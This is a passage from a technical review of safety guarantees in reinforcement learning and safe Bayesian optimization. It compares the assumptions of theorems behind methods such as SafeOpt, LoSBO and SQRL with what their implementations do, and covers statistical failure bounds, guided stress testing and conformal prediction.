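An agent can avoid A without ever having seen A lead to a crash if it accounts for its uncertainty about the crash probability. Suppose recorded data contain n attempts at A, all without a crash, and the agent started by considering every crash probability from 0 to 1 equally likely. It estimates the probability of a crash on the next attempt as 1/(n + 2). A risk-neutral agent with this estimate chooses A after 69 attempts, while an agent that uses CVaR over the worst 5% of outcomes needs 1,399.

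If the true probability of a crash is 1%, the chance of seeing no crash is 50% over 69 attempts but less than one in a million over 1,399. Risk aversion makes a large difference here because the agent includes its own uncertainty in the distribution. The calculation assumes the designer has listed a crash as a possible outcome and assigned it a cost.

*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) tests a similar idea on a simulated driving task. A short route crosses three hazardous cells, and about 27% of drives on it end in a crash. A long route is safe but has a lower mean return. The agent plans from a fixed dataset with many visits to ordinary cells but few to hazardous ones. If each hazardous cell causes a crash on 10% of visits, the chance of seeing no crash in five visits to it is 59%.

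Two of the agents used the same CVaR rule. The first applied it to the single probability that best fitted the data, and the second to a credal set, a set of probabilities that remain plausible. The first agent was unsafe while it had few observations of the hazard, whereas the second was safe throughout. Since they shared an objective, the difference in safety came from how they represented uncertainty.

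### From CVaR to a bound on failures

Maximising CVaR does not limit the probability of failure, even with a perfect model, because the best available policy may still crash often. A minimum level of CVaR does limit it. Suppose every crash gives a return of −200 or less, and no episode returns more than 10. A policy with crash probability p, where p is less than α, then has a CVaR of at most

10 − 210p/α.

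If the designer requires a CVaR of at least 7 over the worst 5%, the crash probability cannot exceed 0.07%.

With a learned model, this limit applies to simulated crashes. CVaR does allow for some error in the model because, by a standard identity, it equals the lowest mean return under any distribution in which no outcome is more than 1/α times as likely as the model predicts. If the model puts the chance of a crash after action A at 0.05% and the true chance is 1%, or 20 times as high, the model's CVaR over the worst 5% is 10 − 210 × 0.0005/0.05 = 7.9, which equals the true mean.

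The model's CVaR is a lower bound on the real mean return if the model never underestimates the probability of any trajectory by more than a factor of 1/α. Under the same condition, the real failure probability is at most 1/α times the predicted one. This condition is strict for long episodes because errors multiply. Over 100 steps, a total factor of 20 allows the model to underestimate each transition's probability by only about 3% if the errors all go the same way.

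No choice of α helps with a crash to which the model assigns zero probability, because CVaR only reweights the model's probabilities, and zero stays zero. A guarantee could also rest on the premise used by provable pessimistic methods, that the confidence set contains the true model. The CVaR would then have to meet the required minimum under every model in the set. Neither an ordinary ensemble nor an unchecked prior satisfies that premise. Stachowicz and Levine do not claim a guarantee for RACER. They aim to reduce failures enough to learn a better policy, and say that a full-size autonomous vehicle would need a true safety constraint.

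## Tests of the assumptions behind the guarantees

A safety proof applies to a real system only if the code runs the algorithm in the theorem and the system satisfies the theorem's premises. Many methods depart from their own theorems. SMBPO averages over an ensemble where its theorem takes a minimum, and the larger versions of ActSafe and SBSRL use neural networks that have no confidence bound. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) measured how much harm one such departure can do in SafeOpt, a 2015 algorithm that tunes a machine's settings while trying to avoid dangerous ones. SafeOpt uses the same Gaussian process bounds as safe model-based learning.

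### The SafeOpt audit

SafeOpt has no dynamics model. Its Gaussian process models an unknown function f that gives the performance of each setting x, such as how well a robot balances with a given controller gain. A setting is safe if f(x) is at least a threshold h. The algorithm starts from one or more settings known to be safe and, after each trial, computes a lower bound on performance,

ℓ(x) = μ(x) − βσ(x).

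It adds a new setting x′ to the safe set if some setting x already in the set satisfies

ℓ(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h,

where d is the distance between the two settings and L is a known limit on how fast f can change. The next trial uses the most uncertain safe setting among those that might be the best or might enlarge the set.

The proof requires the β derived earlier for learned dynamics, which is always larger than the RKHS norm of the unknown function. Fiedler and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, every earlier implementation used a heuristic instead, such as a constant of 2, 3 or 4. Among the methods described above, their examples include *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (the Mars rover study), which used β = 2, and Koller and colleagues' predictive controller, which also used a heuristic.

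The researchers first tested the confidence bound on its own. They generated 100 random one-dimensional functions with a norm of 10 and, for each function, 10,000 datasets of 100 noisy measurements. The Gaussian process had the correct kernel. With β = 2, the function left the predicted band at one or more points in an average of 27% of datasets. The standard deviation was 39 percentage points, so β = 2 must have worked well for some functions and failed almost every time for others.

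All the measurements came from inputs between 0 and 1, but the check covered inputs from −2 to 2. Far from any data, σ is 1, so a band with β = 2 covers only values of f between −2 and 2, but a function with a norm of 10 can reach 10.

A band can fail at some settings without causing an unsafe trial, because SafeOpt may never try those settings. The researchers therefore ran SafeOpt itself 10,000 times on one function, from random safe starting points. SafeOpt tried at least one unsafe setting in 2,862 runs with β = 2, and in none with the proved β, the true norm and δ = 0.01.

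They also compared several versions on 100 functions, with 10,000 runs per function. The table shows final performance as a share of the distance from the safety threshold to the best possible value. LoSBO is an alternative they propose.

| Version | Runs that never started | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.8% |
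| Proved β, norm assumed to be 2.5 | 3.16% | 0.86% | 13.38% | 88.8% |
| Proved β, true norm of 10 | 30.40% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Proved β, norm assumed to be 20 | 68.34% | 0% | 0% | 76.7% |
| LoSBO | 0.018% | 0% | 0% | 90.9% |

The simulations show that β = 2 can fail often even when the kernel and the limit on the slope are correct. The 2,862 failures are a bad case, since they match the rate for the worst of the 100 functions, about seven times the average. The researchers also chose the norm of 10, and β = 2 would probably have failed less often on functions with a smaller norm. Because the simulations were one-dimensional, they do not measure how often SafeOpt fails on real machines, where Fiedler and colleagues acknowledge that heuristic versions have had success.

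In practice, the kernel may be wrong too. Its length scale sets how far apart two inputs can be for data at one to affect the prediction at the other. When the researchers made the length scale four times too long, unsafe runs occurred even when β followed the proved formula.

Finding a working constant by trial and error would cause failures, and SafeOpt is for machines on which no failure is acceptable.

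### A norm that engineers cannot supply

The researchers could calculate the proved β because they constructed the functions and knew their norms. Users do not know the norm, and the table shows the effects of guessing it. Assuming a norm of 2.5 instead of 10 made 1,338 of 10,000 runs unsafe on the worst function. Assuming 20 kept every run safe, but more than two thirds of them never started.

A large β can stop exploration. For example, if the noise variance is 0.01, one measurement leaves a standard deviation of about 0.1 at the measured setting. The lower bound is then below the prediction by 0.2 when β = 2, by 1 when β = 10 and by 2 when β = 20. If the value at the starting setting exceeds the threshold by 0.5, only β = 2 of these three allows the algorithm to certify a neighbouring setting straight away.

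Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2024) argue in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* that engineers currently have no reliable way to derive a bound on the norm from what they know about a machine. For example, an engineer who knows a motor's maximum torque and response time cannot convert those figures into a norm, and the norm of the same function also changes with the kernel. Mathematicians can express the norm in many ways, and for some kernels it is a kind of energy that grows when the function oscillates rapidly.

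Measurements give only a lower limit on the function's norm, so they do not solve the problem. Suppose two exact measurements, at inputs with a kernel value of 0.5, give 1 and −1. The smoothest function through both points has a norm of 2, so the true norm is at least 2. It could be 50 if the function swings up and down between the two points.

The same difficulty affects the proofs for learned dynamics. Vignola and colleagues, for example, leave the user to find a meaningful value for their norm bound B.

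### Using a limit on the slope

LoSBO (Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization) removes the norm from the safety check. It requires the limit L on the slope, which SafeOpt already uses, and a number E that no measurement error exceeds. After measuring y at setting x, it certifies every setting x′ for which

y − E − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h.

The true performance at x is at least y − E, and it can fall by at most L · d(x, x′) between x and x′, so x′ is safe if y − E − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h. With h = 2, y = 3, E = 0.2 and L = 4, the algorithm can move up to 0.2 units from x. The Gaussian process is used only to choose which certified setting to try next, so a wrong kernel or poorly chosen β may waste trials but cannot make one unsafe.

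In the comparison, LoSBO had no unsafe runs and the best final performance, but Fiedler and colleagues calculated L from the true function and added 10%, and they knew the exact noise limit. Unlike SafeOpt, LoSBO has no proof that it eventually finds the best setting it can safely reach, and they suspect that it explores poorly in some unusual cases.

Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, object that users do not know L or the noise limit either, and that estimating L is about as hard as estimating the norm. An engineer can at least interpret L as a maximum rate of change and may be able to derive it from physics or a detailed simulation. Guessing L too high or too low is still risky, as Yang and colleagues showed in their analysis of safe exploration.

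### Estimating the norm from data

Tokmak and colleagues still use the norm but estimate it as the data arrive. Their algorithm generates 1,000 random functions that fit the measurements to within the noise and calculates the norm of each. It discards the largest norms and uses the largest remaining one as the bound. With their settings, a statistical theorem allows it to discard nearly 80.

The theorem relies on an assumption about how the random functions relate to the real one. The earlier version, in *PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024), assumes that the average norm of the random functions is at least as large as the true norm. The 2025 version assumes that the true norm behaves like one more draw from the same distribution as the random functions' norms. With 99% confidence, the estimate is then large enough with probability at least 90%. After accounting for the usual failure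 probability of the confidence bound, all trials are safe with probability at least 89%, which is low for a machine that must never fail.

Tokmak and colleagues tested the estimate on 200 random functions. It was too small for two of them, or 1%, compared with the 10% allowed. But the test favoured the assumption, because the test functions were sums of many kernel functions, like the random functions the algorithm itself uses. In a separate example with a true norm of 5, SafeOpt tried unsafe settings when the assumed norm was 1, and failed to find the best setting in time when the assumed norm was 25. The new algorithm found the best setting without trying any unsafe ones.

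The researchers then trained policies for six simulated machines and changed the simulations, for instance by adding wind. They used the algorithm to learn a correction to each policy's actions, which improved performance on all six machines with no safety violations. SafeOpt with a small assumed norm had frequent violations, including crashes of a lunar lander.

Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that in practice there is one fixed function, and nobody can sample from the distribution it came from. Their assumption therefore amounts to a prior belief about which functions are likely. The user no longer has to guess a number, but the guarantee now depends on this belief.

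The belief matters most at the edge of the safe region. The paper gives the example of a system whose deviation from its target is multiplied by a at every step. Over 100,000 steps, a deviation of 1 shrinks to about 0.00005 if a is 0.9999 and grows to about 22,000 if a is 1.0001. A tiny change in one setting makes the stable system unstable, and its performance collapses. For this reason, Tokmak and colleagues estimate a separate norm for each small region, so that steep changes in unsafe regions do not restrict exploration elsewhere. The collapse is also a reason for caution, because smooth data from the stable side may give little warning of it.

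### A perfectly accurate safety critic

Some methods learn the probability of failure directly. SQRL, which Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Learning to be Safe*, trains a safety critic, a neural network that estimates how likely the agent is to fail after taking a given action. The agent first learns in an environment where failures are tolerable, then moves to a harder task. There it rejects any action whose estimated risk exceeds a threshold ε. It has no dynamics model, but its theorem depends on premises that also matter for model-based methods with learned estimates of risk:

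- After the first phase, the critic gives the true risk for every state and action the agent has experienced.
- Any action that can lead directly to an unsafe state does so with a probability above ε.
- The data from the first phase cover every state and action the agent encounters in the second.
- Every state that is not unsafe has an action that can lead to another such state.

If the dynamics are deterministic, the last premise rules out irrecoverable states, such as the state of the car 8 m from the wall. The first and third premises are hard to reconcile with learning a new task, because the agent is supposed to reach new states. Srinivasan and colleagues say they make these assumptions for the analysis "but *not* in our experiments", and they name unfamiliar inputs to the critic as a problem for future work.

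Even with a perfect critic, the guarantee would have a gap because the theorem bounds a discounted probability. With a discount factor of 0.9, a crash that is certain to happen in twenty steps counts as a risk of 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If ε is 20%, the agent may therefore take an action that makes such a crash inevitable.

When no sampled action passes the check, the code takes the one with the lowest estimated risk. In simulation, the agent failed in about 1% of cases while learning to cross a narrow bridge between lava pits. A four-legged robot learning to walk faster fell about 5% of the time, roughly a third as often as the same algorithm without a critic. These reductions are useful, but the experiments measured failures and performance, not the error in the critic's risk estimates. The failure rates also exclude the first phase, in which the agent deliberately explored unsafe actions.

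### An unsafe set that people have to describe

Every theorem so far takes the list of unsafe states, or the cost of each state, as given. If the list is incomplete, a proof that the agent enters a listed state with probability at most δ only implies

P(failure) ≤ δ + P(the agent enters an unsafe state missing from the list).

The proof does not limit the second term. Some failures, such as a robot falling over, are easy to define, but others, such as driving too close to a cyclist, depend on human judgement. Methods in several 2026 papers therefore learn the constraint from people, so researchers can study what happens when the learned constraint is wrong.

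Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, identify an error that makes unsafe policies look safe. People compare pairs of trajectories, and the usual Bradley–Terry model fits a cost C to each trajectory so that

P(a person prefers trajectory 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(C₁ − C₂)).

Learning costs from people's preferences between trajectories recovers the order of the costs but not necessarily their size. Suppose nine trajectories have a true cost of 1 and a tenth, with a series of collisions, has a cost of 100. The average is 10.9, which is over a limit of 5. A model that assigns the tenth a cost of 10 ranks all ten correctly, but its average is 1.9, which is under the limit. The model already predicts with 99.99% probability that people prefer any of the other nine to the tenth, so further training barely raises the tenth's cost. Safety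 problems commonly involve rare, very high costs like this because one collision often leads to others.

Li and colleagues also ask people whether each trajectory is safe, and train the model to assign unsafe ones a cost at least a set margin above the limit. They prove that this gives every unsafe trajectory a higher cost than the same training without the margin. The correction is in the right direction, but the proof does not show that it is large enough, so an agent could still satisfy the learned constraint while violating the real one.

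Human labels can also be wrong. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) tested this with a method called DROPJ in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*. A person first drives a simulated racing car inside a learned dynamics model for about five minutes. The person then watches pairs of short clips and says whether each clip is safe and, if both are, which is better. The agent learns a reward from 500 answers and uses it to plan. In the basic task, the only hazard is driving onto the grass.

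When the researchers corrupted 60% of the answers about pairs of safe clips, the car still almost never left the road. Wrong answers about pairs with an unsafe clip did much more damage. DROPJ partly withstood an error rate of up to 10% but broke down above 15%.

Real errors seemed rarer. A second person judged the same 600 pairs, and the two people disagreed on 6 (2%) of the 293 pairs with an unsafe clip that both answered. Another 32 pairs with an unsafe clip were answered by only one person, and counting those as disagreements raises the rate to 12%. Both people skipped another 172 pairs, some because the model had produced unrealistic images and others because the answer was debatable.

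Many of the debatable cases were close to the edge of the road. The second person labeled most of them safe, and the car trained on those labels drove near the edge slightly more often, though it stayed off the grass. People who agree about obvious crashes may still disagree about where the boundary between safe and unsafe lies, and a policy trained to maximize reward is likely to operate close to that boundary.

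With several hazards, people also have to decide which matters most. Kazantzidis and colleagues added potholes and other cars, and gave each hazard a weight. Giving grass a slightly higher weight than potholes kept the car on the road but led it to hit more potholes. Giving less weight to collisions with other cars increased both those collisions and pothole hits, because some collisions pushed the car into potholes. The paper includes a theorem stating that its reward models prioritise safety, but the proof shows only that safety answers have a stronger influence during training and does not establish a limit on the number of accidents.

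*Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) points out that earlier work also assumes people or designers can separate safety from performance in advance. Real preferences often mix the two. Someone who prefers a slower drive may consider the faster one dangerous or merely uncomfortable.

The most direct test compares a learned constraint with the true one, which is hidden from the learner. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) does this on five simulated tasks. Its method reduced violations of the true constraint by 34.6% to 96.8% compared with an earlier method, ICSDICE. No reduction reached 100%, so the policies still violated the constraint on every task.

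### Ensembles away from their data

The neural-network versions of these methods also assume that an ensemble's range of predictions reliably contains the true next state. A direct test would collect transitions the networks have not seen, sort them by distance from the training data and count how many fall within the predicted range. The results described earlier for ActSafe, SOOPER and SBSRL are costs and returns, which test calibration only indirectly, because an agent with a badly calibrated ensemble can still stay within its budget if the budget is generous or the agent avoids unfamiliar states.

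Ni and colleagues' slot-machine example is also indirect evidence. It suggests that disagreement can identify missing data, but a safety bound also requires the disagreement to be large enough relative to the error. If five networks differ by 1 cm and are all wrong by 10 cm, their disagreement may correctly mark the state as unfamiliar, but a bound of twice the disagreement would be only 2 cm, which is far too small.

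Even if the ensemble used in a worst-case calculation were ideal, the range of its five networks' predictions would contain the truth only two thirds of the time. By the same reasoning as for LAMBDA's five sampled models, the truth would be above all five predictions one time in six and below all five just as often. Real networks may do worse because they share the same data and architecture and can make the same mistake.

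Designers can widen the ensemble's range until it covers enough of a set of held-out transitions. This calibrates the ensemble for similar transitions, but an exploring agent also needs calibration where it has no data. The SafeOpt tests show that a fixed multiplier can fail badly there, even for a Gaussian process with the correct kernel. The results for these methods therefore do not verify the assumption of calibration away from the data.

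### Theorems and implementations compared

In the table, the measurements come from simulations, and most tested a version of the algorithm that the theorem does not fully cover.

| Method | What the theorem assumes | What the code does | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt | Known bound on the norm, known slope limit, safe starting settings | Earlier versions use a constant β, such as 2, 3 or 4 | With β = 2, 3.95% of runs unsafe on average and 28.62% on the worst function |
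| LoSBO | Known slope limit and noise limit, safe starting settings | Follows the theorem, with limits taken from the true function | No unsafe runs |
| Norm estimation, 2025 version | True norm behaves like those of the random functions | Uses finite sums of kernel bumps as the random functions | Norm underestimated for 2 of 200 functions |
| PS2-RL | Exactly known dynamics | Checks safety at finitely many moments, in a simulator with those dynamics | All 10,000 test episodes safe on each task |
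| Recovery-based shielding | Calibrated model and Gaussian predictions | Uses a sparse Gaussian process and slightly undersized ellipsoids | No failures at the end of training on ten tasks, but some early violations |
| ActSafe | Smooth dynamics with a known norm bound, safe starting policies | Larger version uses an ensemble, after 200,000 steps of data collection | Fewer violations than three other algorithms, not counting the initial data |
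| SOOPER | Calibrated model and a safe prior policy | Larger version uses an ensemble | Estimated cost within budget on five tasks |
| SBSRL | Known norm bound, safe starting policy and enough sampled functions | Uses 30 functions, or five neural networks | Cost within budget in every episode |
| SMBPO | Calibrated model and the worst predicted next state | Averages over an ensemble | Fewer falls than without the penalty |
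| CAP | Finitely many states and a sufficiently large penalty | Adjusts the penalty after each episode | 1.7 of 100 episodes over the limit in HalfCheetah, 93.3 of 200 in Car-Racing |
| SQRL | Perfect critic and first-phase data that cover the new task | Uses a neural network and takes the least risky action if none passes | Failure rates of about 1% and 5% on two tasks, not counting the first phase |

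## From failure counts to statistical guarantees

A failure count can support a statistical guarantee even when no theorem covers the algorithm that produced the policy. The policy must have stopped learning, and the trials must be independent and drawn from the conditions in which the policy will operate. The inference doesn't require a dynamics model or a smoothness assumption.

### The bound after trials without a failure

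A policy that fails each trial with probability p gets through n trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1% and n = 300, this is 4.9%, and for any higher p it is lower still. After 300 trials without a failure, an engineer can therefore rule out failure rates above 1% with 95% confidence. In general, the bound is the value of p that solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

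because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning in robots and other machines, gives the bound as 13.9% after 20 trials and 5.8% after 50. A bound of 0.01% takes about 30,000 trials.

If some trials fail, the Clopper–Pearson method gives an exact bound. This bound is the failure rate at which that many failures or fewer would occur only 5% of the time. The table shows how many trials each bound requires at 95% confidence.

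| Failure rate to rule out | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| Above 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| Above 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 4,700 | about 6,300 |
| Above 0.01% | about 30,000 | about 47,000 | about 63,000 |

The tester has to fix the number of trials in advance. Someone who plans 299 trials, sees a failure and then extends the test to 473 has given the policy two chances to pass, so the confidence is lower than 95%. Sequential tests correct for these extra chances. *Physical AI* describes one for comparing robot policies that stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough and needs up to 32% fewer trials.

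GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) use the Clopper–Pearson bound in *CORE-RL* as an acceptance test for policies whose inner workings the buyer cannot inspect. They trained four policies for each of three Safety Gymnasium tasks and ran each policy for 10,000 episodes. An episode failed if the robot did not complete the task or if its total cost exceeded 100. A policy passed if the upper bound on its failure rate was at most 5%. Only two of the twelve policies passed. One policy for a simulated car failed in 4.6% of episodes but was rejected because its upper bound was 5.1%.

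One of the two successful policies controlled a four-legged robot and never exceeded the cost limit of 100, which gives an upper bound of 0.04% on the rate of that kind of failure. That limit was generous, since the policy had trained with a limit of 25, and the bound does not cover episodes with costs between 25 and 100.

### Comparing two methods

Showing that one method fails less often than another takes more trials than bounding a single failure rate. For true failure rates p₁ and p₂, the usual approximation for the number of episodes per method is

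n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, or an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. Distinguishing a 1% failure rate from 0.5% takes about 4,700 episodes per method. Larger differences take far fewer. Detecting a hundredfold reduction from 1%, similar to the one Eisele and colleagues reported for Dyna-SAuR, takes about 800.

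Papers in this field typically use five or ten random seeds. Each seed is one complete training run, which can produce thousands of episodes. Episodes from the same run share a policy, so a tester who pools them as if they were independent can badly misjudge the failure rate. Suppose one training run in ten produces a policy that fails in 10% of episodes, and the others produce policies that never fail. The average failure rate is 1%, but ten seeds have a 35% chance of including no bad policy, in which case no number of test episodes will reveal a failure.

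For a claim about one finished policy, the sample size is the number of episodes, and one seed is enough, which is why GS and colleagues used one seed per policy. For a claim about the training algorithm, the sample size is the number of seeds. If ten training runs all give safe policies, the zero-failure bound on the share of runs that give an unsafe policy is 26%. With five runs, it is 45%.

### When the bound stops applying

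During learning, each episode tests a different policy. A training run of 300 episodes without a failure still supports a bound of 1%, but only on the average failure probability of the 300 policies already used. The bound does not cover the next policy, which could fail every time.

A change in conditions can have the same effect. The second policy that passed GS and colleagues' test controlled a simulated point robot and failed in 2.9% of episodes. Adding random noise to its actions barely changed the failure rate, but adding noise to its observations as well raised the rate to 68%.

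If the tester knows how much the conditions will differ, they can adjust the bound. Suppose wet roads make up 1% of the tests but 20% of real driving. No road condition is then more than 20 times as common in use as in the tests, so a 1% bound on the failure rate in the tests becomes a 20% bound in use. The tester can get a better bound by testing more on wet roads.

Reporting only the best of several policies also weakens the result. A policy that fails 1% of the time has a 4.9% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. Among ten such policies, the chance that at least one does so is about 40%, and a researcher who then reports that policy will overstate its safety. The simplest remedy is to run fresh tests on the chosen policy. Alternatively, the researcher can divide the permitted 5% error among the ten candidates, which raises the number of failure-free trials each one needs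 from 299 to about 530. GS and colleagues made this kind of correction for the nine noise levels at which they tested each policy.

Small risks accumulate over episodes as they do over steps, so a risk of 0.1% per episode again means a 63% chance of a failure within 1,000 episodes. For a policy to have a 95% chance of completing all 1,000 safely, its risk per episode must be no more than about 0.005%. Confirming that takes about 58,000 trials without a failure, which is 58 times the number of episodes the testing is meant to cover.

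### Searching for rare failures

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, illustrate how much testing rare failures require with a company for which one accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. By the 3/n rule, showing that accidents happen less than once per 100 million miles takes about 300 million miles without one. Rare failures are hard to find even in a simulator. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) gives the example of a controller for the four-legged Go2 robot that fails 3.6 times in 10,000 runs. Seeing 100 failures, enough to estimate the rate to within about 10%, takes around 280,000 runs.

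Random testing does worst when a failure requires two unusual conditions at once. *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026) shows that the probabilities of the two conditions then multiply. If a rare road layout and a rare sensor error are independent and each occurs once in 1,000 runs, they occur together once in a million runs.

Uesato and colleagues instead direct the tests towards situations likely to cause failure. They train a neural network to predict, from the starting conditions, the probability that the agent will fail. The finished agent fails too rarely to provide training data, so the network learns mainly from earlier versions of the agent, which failed more often. The tester then draws many random starting conditions, picks the one with the highest predicted risk, and runs the agent from there.

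The researchers tested this on a simulated car and on a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing. The first two rows of the table give the median over five agents.

| Episodes needed | Car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| To find a failure, random tests | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| To find a failure, guided tests | 5 | 33 |
| To estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three, random tests | 11,000 | 510,000 |
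| To estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three, guided tests | 750 | 15,000 |

The humanoid had trained for fewer than 300,000 episodes, so a random test as long as all of its training could easily have missed every failure. Among 50 versions of the humanoid agent, 36 never failed in random testing, so random testing could not distinguish them. The guided method found a version more than three times as reliable as a random choice among those 36.

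A guided search finds failures much more often than they occur in use, so estimating the real failure rate requires a correction called importance sampling. Each failure counts with the weight

probability of this start in use / probability of this start in the search.

For example, suppose one start in 1,000 is icy and the agent fails on 10% of icy starts and on no others, so the true failure rate is 0.01%. If a tester makes 500 of 1,000 trials icy, about 50 will fail. Weighting each failure by 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 gives an estimate of 50 × 0.002/1,000 = 0.01%, which matches the true rate. A thousand random trials would probably contain no failures.

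Later work has applied such searches to commercial software. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested a self-driving truck's planner in a simulator where another vehicle cuts in ahead. They added random errors to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. None of 2,000 random simulations ended in a collision, which bounds the collision rate at 0.15%. Adaptive stress testing, which trains a reinforcement learning agent to choose harmful errors, produced collisions in 94.6% of 300 simulations. A second method, which trains a generative model on the most dangerous errors found so far, produced nine collisions in 300 simulations.

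These percentages measure how successful the search was rather than the risk on the road. The stress-testing agent kept finding variations on one pattern, and the sensor errors it found were much less probable under the assumed noise model than those found by the generative method. In four of the nine collisions found by the generative method, the truck could not physically have braked hard enough to avoid the crash. Warner and colleagues attribute the other five to the planner. They chose the noise model as an upper limit on sensor error, so a truck with better sensors may never encounter these errors.

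A search that finds a failure shows that the failure exists, at least in the simulator, but a search that finds none is weak evidence of safety. The zero-failure bound requires trials drawn from the conditions of use, and a search deliberately selects trials differently. If the network wrongly predicts that a dangerous situation is harmless, the search never tests that situation, and the corrected estimate may also be zero. Uesato and colleagues tried a simpler search that repeats the situations in which the agent failed during training. It found no failures for one humanoid agent, although that agent still failed in other situations. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) notes that common search methods usually cover only a limited part of the possible failures.

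A tester can protect against this by including some ordinary random starts. If 300 of the 3,000 trials start at random and none of them fails, the 1% bound holds no matter how badly the search performed.

### Conformal prediction

Failure counts apply to whole episodes. A safety filter needs a bound on the error of its next prediction, and conformal prediction can supply one for any model, including a neural network. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, describe the basic version, which works as follows:

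1. Fit the model, and set aside n measurements that the fitting did not use.
2. For each of these measurements, record the size of the model's error.
3. Choose a miss rate α, and find the error that ranks (n + 1)(1 − α) from the smallest, rounding up. Call it q.
4. For a new input, predict the range from q below the model's prediction to q above it.

With 99 test stops of a car and α = 5%, q is the 95th smallest error. If the new stop and the 99 others are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable, the new error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. It is therefore one of the 95 smallest with probability 95%, in which case the true stopping distance lies in the predicted range. This guarantee holds however inaccurate the model is, although a poor model gives a wide range.

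The 95% is an average over all stops. If one stop in 20 is an emergency stop, the range could be wrong for every emergency and still reach 95% by being right for all the gentle stops. Very low miss rates also require a lot of data. For α = 0.01%, the method needs at least 9,999 measurements, because with fewer the required rank is higher than n and the range is infinite.

Data from a learning agent are not exchangeable, since each state depends on the previous one and the policy keeps changing. Gibbs and Candès therefore adjust the working miss rate αₜ after every prediction:

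αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − eₜ),

where eₜ is 1 if the range missed the true value and 0 otherwise, and λ is a step size. Each miss widens the later ranges and each success narrows them slightly. If αₜ falls below zero, the range becomes infinite and cannot miss, so αₜ never moves far outside the interval from 0 to 1. Adding up all the adjustments then shows that, after T steps, the share of misses differs from α by at most

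(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + λ) / (λT).

This holds for any sequence of data, but it bounds only an average over time, so all the misses could fall within one dangerous manoeuvre. The average can also take a long time to settle. With a target of 2% and the step size of 0.005 that Gibbs and Candès used, the formula allows a miss rate of almost 22% over the first 1,000 steps and 4% over the first 10,000. A later version, in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), keeps the miss rate close to the target over every local stretch of time, but that is still an average. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (2026) studies the extra prediction error that enforcing a long-run average can cause.

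### A conformal margin in a safety filter

*Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses adaptive conformal prediction inside a control barrier function. Its algorithm, SafeCARL, starts from a physical model with wrong parameters and learns a correction in which the control input enters linearly. At each step, the filter predicts the slack in the barrier inequality, which is the margin by which it will hold, and after the step it records the prediction error. It accepts an input only if the predicted slack is at least the conformal bound q, and otherwise finds the nearest input that meets this condition.

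The theorem states that the barrier inequality holds at each step with probability at least 1 − α. But its proof applies the basic conformal formula, which requires exchangeable data, and Zhou and colleagues note that this condition can easily fail when a robot collects data and refines its model. In that case, adaptive conformal prediction guarantees only a miss rate averaged over time, so the proof does not establish the per-step claim.

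The margin still helped in simulation. Zhou and colleagues trained the system 100 times on each task with α = 2%, and counted a run as safe if the system never left the safe set in any training episode. On a cart-pole, 100% of runs were safe with the margin and 19% were safe using the same filter without it. On a quadrotor, 98% were safe with the margin and 0% without it.

This comparison isolates the effect of the margin, and the difference is too large to be due to chance, but it does not confirm the 2% target. If each step had an independent 2% chance of violating safety, 87% of runs would fail within 100 steps, so the filter did much better than the theorem guarantees. But 100 runs are too few to show that at most 2% of runs fail. The upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 3% with no failures and 6% with two.

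Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, claim less for a similar filter that works from camera images. They call their guarantee soft because it limits the long-run share of wrong safety estimates rather than the chance of an accident. The guarantee also concerns a safety score that a neural network has learned, and the backup policy, which comes from the same network, has no proof of safety.

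Conformal prediction can also replace the smoothness assumption in SafeOpt, the tuning algorithm that Fiedler and colleagues audited. Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, guarantee that at most a chosen fraction of trials is unsafe, whatever the function looks like. If measurements of safety are noisy, the guarantee holds with a chosen probability. The fraction has to be above zero. For example, a limit of 10% over 50 trials allows five unsafe ones. This is acceptable when tuning a radio network but not when one failure would destroy the machine.

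### A policy no worse than the old one

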